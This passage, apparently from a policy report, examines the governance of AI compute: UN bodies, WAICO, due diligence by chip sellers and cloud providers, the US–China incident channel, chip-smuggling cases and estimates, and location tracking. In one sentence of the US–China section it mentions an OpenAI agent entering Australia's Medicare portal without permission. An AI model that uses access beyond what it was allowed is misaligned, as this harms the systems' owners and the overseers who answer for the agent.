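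Signing the Seoul commitments does not give a company access to chips. The Chinese developer Zhipu was one of the sixteen original signatories, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. BIS said Zhipu's AI research helped modernise China's military, and a promise to manage model risks does little to address that concern.

The texts on access to AI compute are too vague to oblige anyone to sell chips or computing time. UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. A government could follow it by paying for a shared supercomputer in Kenya, buying cloud time for Kenyan universities or training engineers. The Compact doesn't specify an amount or which states must pay. The New Delhi charter leaves national laws in place, so a state can support it and still refuse an export licence.

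Resolution 78/311, which China proposed, is the most useful of these texts to a critic of export controls, because it favours a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. Malaysian companies need a BIS licence to buy H100s and German companies don't, which China could call discrimination. The United States could answer that the resolution isn't binding and that the phrase doesn't address security exceptions. Malaysia's claim under WTO rules is a much stronger legal argument.

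### The UN scientific panel

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls compute a key lever for AI governance. But the UN has given no body power over compute. The two AI bodies it created in August 2025 study and discuss AI.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel publishes one main report a year, which must synthesise existing research and be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The panel could therefore report that a few countries hold most of the world's compute, but not recommend that the United States license more chip exports to Malaysia.

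The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. According to its web page, the report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also says that governments need evidence before they act but may not get it until it is too late.

The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the panel's finding that in 2025 the United States hosted 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. The newspaper also presents these as shares of all AI computing capacity, which is a broader claim than the panel's. The count omits small and secret clusters. The 1,000 H100s in the Malaysian rental would add to the rest of the world's share, not China's.

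The panel cannot fill these gaps by inspection. The resolution gives it no right to demand records from a data centre or question a chip seller, and the panel's staff support has to come from existing UN resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions. The panel could still help a future inspectorate by agreeing on how to measure compute, since governments can't easily verify a limit that each measures differently.

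### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and other groups together for up to two days a year. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations.

The co-chairs of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary instead of negotiating a declaration. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the points on which they saw agreement emerging, including that unequal access to computing power, data and skills affects which countries can develop and govern AI. The summary also records calls for more investment in computing power, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, though neither point commits a government to spend anything.

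Human rights divided the participants more than access did. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to follow international human rights law. The article argues that universal access to AI is the one recurring theme that could produce commitments. That seems right, because a rich government can pay for other countries' cloud time without changing its own laws. Governments would find it much harder to agree on export controls, which those with the most chips regard as a matter of national security.

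Wider access may also increase dependence. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, objects that the UN wants to spread AI with investment from the same large companies whose power worries the panel. The objection is strongest for rented compute. A university in Ghana that gets free time in an American company's data centre has to follow the company's terms and could lose access if American policy changed. But without that access it might have no advanced chips at all, so McNeil's point is a better argument for choosing among several suppliers than against access.

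Another UN initiative launched that week, the AI for Good Global Commission, has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes its mandate as practical rather than regulatory, meant to expand access and build trust. Its members do not include civil society groups or academics.

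The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could go a little further. Its co-chairs have to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which could include compute. But the resolution limits both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters, and the main official reason for restricting AI chips is that they might help a foreign army. The two bodies can therefore discuss a shortage of chips in African hospitals, but not whether China's army should have H100s. The General Assembly may reconsider both mandates in its session that starts in September 2027.

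### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a Chinese state news report, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It is more formal than the UN Dialogue, since an agreement that creates an intergovernmental organisation is normally a treaty. Xinhua gives no date for the agreement's entry into force, so WAICO may not have begun to operate.

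Xinhua reports broad aims for WAICO, which is to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The report mentions no power to license chips, inspect data centres or settle disputes about supply. Members could later give WAICO such powers, but only over themselves. According to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026), the founders come from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, so they do not include the United States, where the largest designers of AI chips are based.

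Indonesia and Brazil are founding members, and both are among the five countries that BIS added to its licence requirement four months later. The organisation might be useful to these two governments mainly as a route to Chinese chips and cloud services, though that would depend on how many chips Chinese companies could spare.

### What due diligence asks of a chip seller

General standards for business are more demanding than the AI texts. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should respect human rights wherever it operates, even if the local government doesn't. It should also carry out due diligence, which means looking for harm connected with its business, acting on what it finds, checking whether its action worked and reporting on it. The OECD's 2018 guidance sets out a similar process. This due diligence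 is separate from states' duty to prevent serious harm from their territory.

What a company should do about harm depends on its part in it:

| The company's part | Expected response |
|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop, and help to put the harm right |
| It contributes to the harm | Stop contributing, use its influence on the others involved and help to put the harm right |
| It is linked to the harm only through a customer's use of its product | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship if that fails |

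Suppose a police force in a country with no licence requirement orders 1,000 H100s to track an ethnic minority by their faces. If Nvidia knows nothing of the plan despite reasonable checks, its ordinary sale probably only links it to the abuse. If its engineers knowingly adapt the system to recognise the minority, Nvidia contributes to the abuse. Many cases fall between these two, such as when a seller ignores newspaper reports about the buyer. The Guiding Principles treat the difference as a matter of degree, and a seller that keeps supplying the police after clear warnings moves closer to contributing.

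Under the Guiding Principles, Nvidia should investigate a police buyer more closely than a supermarket before a sale, because the possible harm is more severe. It could ask what the system is for, bar the buyer from reselling the chips, and refuse the order if the answers are unconvincing. The Guiding Principles can therefore give a seller a reason to refuse a sale, which none of the AI texts does.

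The New York Times reported in 2020 that a computing centre in Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs, used Intel and Nvidia chips to process surveillance footage. Both companies said they had not known. That may well have been true, because a distributor or server maker often stands between the chip designer and the final user. But the Guiding Principles expect companies to look for such uses, so a company that never asked has a weak defence in saying it did not know.

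These standards and BIS's rules give different reasons to refuse a customer. Human rights due diligence concerns harm to people, regardless of the customer's nationality or how many chips it wants. Renting out 100 H100s for the persecution of a minority would be unacceptable, even though the total is far below the American threshold of 12 million TPP. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s to recommend shoes may raise no serious concern. A BIS licence does not show that a sale meets these standards, because officials may approve an export that would still lead to serious abuse.

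### What it asks of a cloud provider

A cloud provider has more influence than a chip seller because it can cut off the customer at any time. Nvidia can refuse later orders, software or repairs, but it usually can't take back chips a customer has bought. In the Malaysian rental, the Singapore company should find out who the Chinese customer is, ban abusive uses in the contract, give outsiders a way to report abuse, and suspend the service if a serious report proves true.

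A compute provider should check high-risk customers before the rental begins and investigate when there is a specific warning, rather than monitor everything customers do. Constant monitoring could expose private data and infringe the rights of the people in that data.

In 2025, after The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft reviewed its own business records and disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content. The case shows that a provider can act without inspecting every calculation, but may depend on journalists to discover the problem.

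Outsiders have few ways to enforce these standards. Governments that adhere to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must run an office that hears complaints. Somebody could complain about Nvidia to the American office, which can offer mediation but can't order Nvidia to stop a sale or pay compensation. Malaysia and Singapore have not adhered to the guidelines, so neither has such an office to hear complaints about the Singapore company.

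The EU has turned part of these standards into binding law, but its 2024 due-diligence directive does little about how chips are used. The directive covers a company's suppliers more fully than its customers. Downstream, it mainly covers business partners that distribute, transport or store the company's products. It also excludes the distribution of goods under EU export control once the authorities have approved the export. The H100 is under EU export control, so the directive relies on the licensing decision in cases where the Guiding Principles would require the seller to reconsider the sale.

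More detailed advice may follow. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office and the consultancy BSR began work in July 2026 on building due diligence into the design of AI products. A cloud provider could, for example, design its system to suspend one abusive customer without interrupting a hospital on the same servers.

### The US–China dialogue

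The US and Chinese governments, which have the most compute, have also made political commitments to each other. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House calls the November talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

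US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a plan for AI cooperation between the US and China shortly before the two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and spoke about AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an hour-long meeting between the leaders but no separate session on AI. It reports that the governments had agreed only "in principle" to explore an incident channel, whose scope and operation remained unclear. The article does not confirm that the formal dialogue began or that the channel works.

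The next day, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also put it more narrowly, saying no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The narrower version might not cover a single drone strike. Either version would govern how an army uses AI but not how many chips it may have.

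The incident channel would need domestic rules in each country before it could do much. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent entering computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the OpenAI agent's visit to Australia's Medicare portal had happened in China, it might have counted as the unauthorised entry Triolo described, but it may not have been serious enough to meet Chan's description.

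Neither government has offered to discuss chip controls through the dialogue. Trump said in September that he did not want to open up American technology to China. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China called for closer coordination on AI safety but did not mention the chip restrictions. Keeping the subjects separate may help the incident channel survive a trade dispute. It also means a Chinese company that loses access to rented H100s in Malaysia cannot expect to regain it through the dialogue.

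China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A channel between only the US and Chinese governments would leave out other countries that American or Chinese companies' systems might harm. If another American AI agent entered the computers of Australia's Medicare system, the Australian government would have to learn of it from OpenAI, the US government or its own security staff.

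## What enforcement records show about reach

The UN's AI bodies and the US–China dialogue have no power to inspect data centres, so the evidence on how far existing norms change conduct comes from court cases, customs data, company accounts and researchers' estimates. These sources show more about breaches than about compliance, because a supplier that turns a smuggler away usually leaves no public record.

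### Prosecutions and settlements

Federal prosecutors in New York brought the largest AI-chip case in March 2026, against three people associated with the server maker Super Micro. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that most of these went on to China in unmarked boxes. Prosecutors put a value on the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

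The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. The other two, a co-founder of Super Micro and a fugitive sales manager, had not pleaded guilty by then. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

Several smaller cases involve similar goods. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on chip tracking, describes two that began in California, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the quantity in a third:

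| Defendant | Allegation or admission | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese nationals in California | Shipped Nvidia chips through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia from October 2022 to July 2025 | Charged in August 2025 |
| Hao Global | Diverted 1,776 H100s, which are believed to have reached China | Plea deal |
| Owner of Earthmade Computer in California | Sent more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user papers | Arrested in October 2026 |

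In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American manufacturer, reached a $252 million settlement for exporting chipmaking equipment, not AI chips, to China without licences. Mariani, in *Export Controls Beyond Security*, calls it the second-largest settlement in BIS's history. It shows that a breach can be expensive for a company with a US business to protect, but a shell company in Malaysia has much less to lose.

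A guilty plea is strong evidence that a particular diversion happened, while an indictment is still an allegation. Neither shows how common smuggling is, and a rise in cases could mean more smuggling or better detection. *5G CATS* points out that investigators reconstructed the diversions from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. The lack of a case about chips shipped in mid-2026 is therefore weak evidence that none were diverted.

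Enforcement also depends on which country's law the smuggler broke. According to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But it does prosecute fraud, and four people there face charges over chips. A trader could go to prison in Singapore for lying to a supplier there about the final customer, but without the lie might have broken only American law.

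### The allegations against Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It says it complies with US export controls, and no charges against it have become public, as IBTimes Australia's *Megaspeed International* notes.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026) gives the official timeline. The department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

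The suspicion rests partly on imported processors that Nvidia didn't find at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, the imports contained at least 136,000 graphics processors, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them.

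BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the site visit (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). They were the first additions since October 2025. Reuters had reported in June that Washington was holding back more than 100 other listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Some of the delay may therefore have been a political choice that more inspectors would not have changed.

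Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued that blacklisting Megaspeed would do almost nothing because BIS left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends American control to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* convincingly counters that the foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide. Megaspeed therefore needs a licence for them anyway, and the blacklisting adds a presumption that BIS will deny it. Without Footnote 4, Megaspeed may still be free to buy some weaker foreign-made chips and networking parts.

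Malaysia's response may matter more to the company's existing business. Its trade ministry said it would advise data-centre operators not to provide space or services to the seven companies. This is only advice, but an operator that needs American chips has good reason to follow it.

### How researchers estimate smuggling

Using two methods, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute.

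Epoch AI began its smuggling estimate with alleged diversions totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of that total, so the total depends heavily on two unfinished cases. Epoch AI then reduced the figure to allow for false or exaggerated reports and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling.

The second adjustment, for undetected smuggling, matters most. If investigators have established that 100,000 chips were diverted, a detection rate of 80% implies a true total of 125,000, a rate of 25% implies 400,000, and a rate of 10% implies a million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI's central assumption of about 25% is influenced by the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

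The other method starts with sellers inside China. Journalists found dozens of vendors, and Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors by the likely sales of each. For example, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips a year each would sell 120,000 in total. If such vendors handle 82% of the trade, the whole trade would be about 146,000 chips a year. A few large dealers can change the result a lot, because the assumed annual sales per vendor range from about 200 chips to 12,000, and go higher for part of 2025.

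The diversion route gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale route about 700,000. Epoch AI also compares its combined result with two others, from CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
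| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates differ partly because they are based on different assumptions about the mix of chips. H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak speed relative to the H100's, so one B200 counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or the newer B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes fewer of the older A100s than CNAS does.

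The agreement between the three estimates is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's approach and some of its numbers for the resale route. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, the error would affect all three.

Customs data provide a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because countries often record the same trade differently. For instance, if a server assembled in Malaysia passes through Hong Kong, China may record Malaysia as its origin while Malaysia records Hong Kong as its destination.

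### Licensed sales, rentals and Chinese chips

There seems to be no public count of the H200s that reached China after BIS opened case-by-case review in January 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling H200s under licence. The company earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, but that figure does not show how many H200s it had delivered.

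Beijing is partly responsible for the low sales. Mariani reports that China restricted H200 imports to protect its own chip industry. China had earlier imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before Washington restricted them in April 2025. When Washington relented in July, China similarly limited H20 imports itself. The volume of licensed sales is therefore a poor measure of how strict the American rules are.

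Rented compute is even harder to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide from 2022 to 2025, of which about nine million were available to rent. Chinese customers can't have rented more than that, but they shared those chips with all other customers, so this upper limit is a poor estimate of their actual use.

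There is better evidence that the rentals took place. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes Chinese engineers who carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and rented servers there. In November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation, which found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI leaves rentals out of its smuggling estimate because US rules generally allowed them at the time.

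Domestic chips supply a growing part of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's largest source of compute, at least by advertised speed. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes new controls.

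Production can grow in this way while its share of the world total shrinks. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts Huawei's production capacity at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and projects 2.2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

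Advertised speed may also overstate how useful the Chinese chips are. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the domestic supply in 2025 as prone to defects and split among many developers, which makes a large training run difficult.

### Ways to check where chips are and who uses them

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls rest on abilities they don't themselves supply: verifying the end user after a sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping restricted companies from renting equivalent compute. Each available method of checking covers only part of this:

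| Method | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Who the buyer says it is and who appears to own it | Shell companies and false papers |
| Site visits | What equipment is present that day | Fake equipment, or chips moved after the visit |
| Location signals | Roughly where a working chip is | Disconnected chips |
| Customer records at the data centre | Who rents the chips | Intermediaries and incomplete records |

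Customer checks are cheap and happen before the chips leave, but they depend on what the buyer discloses. Inspectors who visit a site are harder to deceive, though the Super Micro case shows that it is possible. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China when Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of "dummy" servers before a Commerce Department inspection and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

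A visit can also have the wrong purpose. A broker who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company told journalists that the order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff, who wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

BIS cannot visit every site. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, reports that the agency's budget is a fraction of the money involved in the smuggling it polices. More staff would allow more visits, but an inspector can still arrive after the chips have left.

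Chips that report their own location would help with this. A trusted server sends a chip a fresh request, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. In optical fibre, a signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen are about 2,500 kilometres apart, so a round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because busy networks also cause delays.

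The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing. However, on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in general, although a determined smuggler may still evade it.

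The Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad, was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. This was the last such approval it needed, but both chambers still had to pass the final package. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that gave the department up to a year and let it choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that operators could prepare for an audit they expect. The dummy servers support this criticism, and unannounced visits would be harder to prepare for.

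Location tracking would not detect the Malaysian rental, because all 1,000 H100s would correctly report that they were in Malaysia while the Chinese company used them from Shanghai. Only the data centre's records could reveal the customer, which is why ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for rules that make compute providers identify their customers.

### Whether the controls hold Chinese developers back

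One argument that the controls work is that China has far less AI compute than the United States. China has about a tenth of the world's total, and adding smuggled chips would still leave it far behind. Its domestic factories can't quickly make up the difference. Epoch AI's upper estimate for smuggled chips, 1.6 million H100-equivalents, is only about 7% of the world's stock. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

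Keeping older American chips from a developer still denies it something useful, even if newer ones exist. IFP, a Washington research organisation, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concedes that the controls limit Chinese compute but doubts that they will stop China from developing advanced AI. It argues that brokers keep finding ways around the controls and that better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware. It adds that a country can gain more from using smaller models widely than from training the best one. Liu and Lee argue that the controls push China to become self-reliant. The Townhall article compares the controls with the American satellite restrictions of 1998,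 which encouraged foreign manufacturers to design satellites without American parts.

The price of smuggled chips is good evidence that the controls have some effect. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and in one reported case chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if Huawei's chips or better algorithms were an easy substitute. But the premium shows that a company with enough money can still get the chips, which supports Chatham House's point about brokers.

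DeepSeek is weaker evidence for the efficiency argument than it first appears. The company reportedly trained its model on a few thousand H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had adapted to the 2022 US export limits. DeepSeek showed that skilled engineers can work around slower connections between American chips, which is much easier than doing without the chips.

American developers can also use better algorithms. If a new method halves the compute that every model needs, a developer with ten times as many chips keeps that advantage. Efficiency gains therefore do little to close a gap in compute, but they do reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of capability. The evidence on quantity supports the controls if the aim is to keep China behind the United States, but Chatham House has the better argument if the aim is to keep Chinese developers from ever building a model with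 a particular capability, such as finding serious software flaws.

The claim about self-reliance is harder to test. Huawei's output is growing, but Beijing was already supporting domestic chipmakers and has itself restricted American imports, so output might have grown even under looser controls. Data on which chips trained particular Chinese models, and where, would help separate these explanations. BIS will receive some information about rentals through licence applications under the November 2026 rule, but may not publish it.
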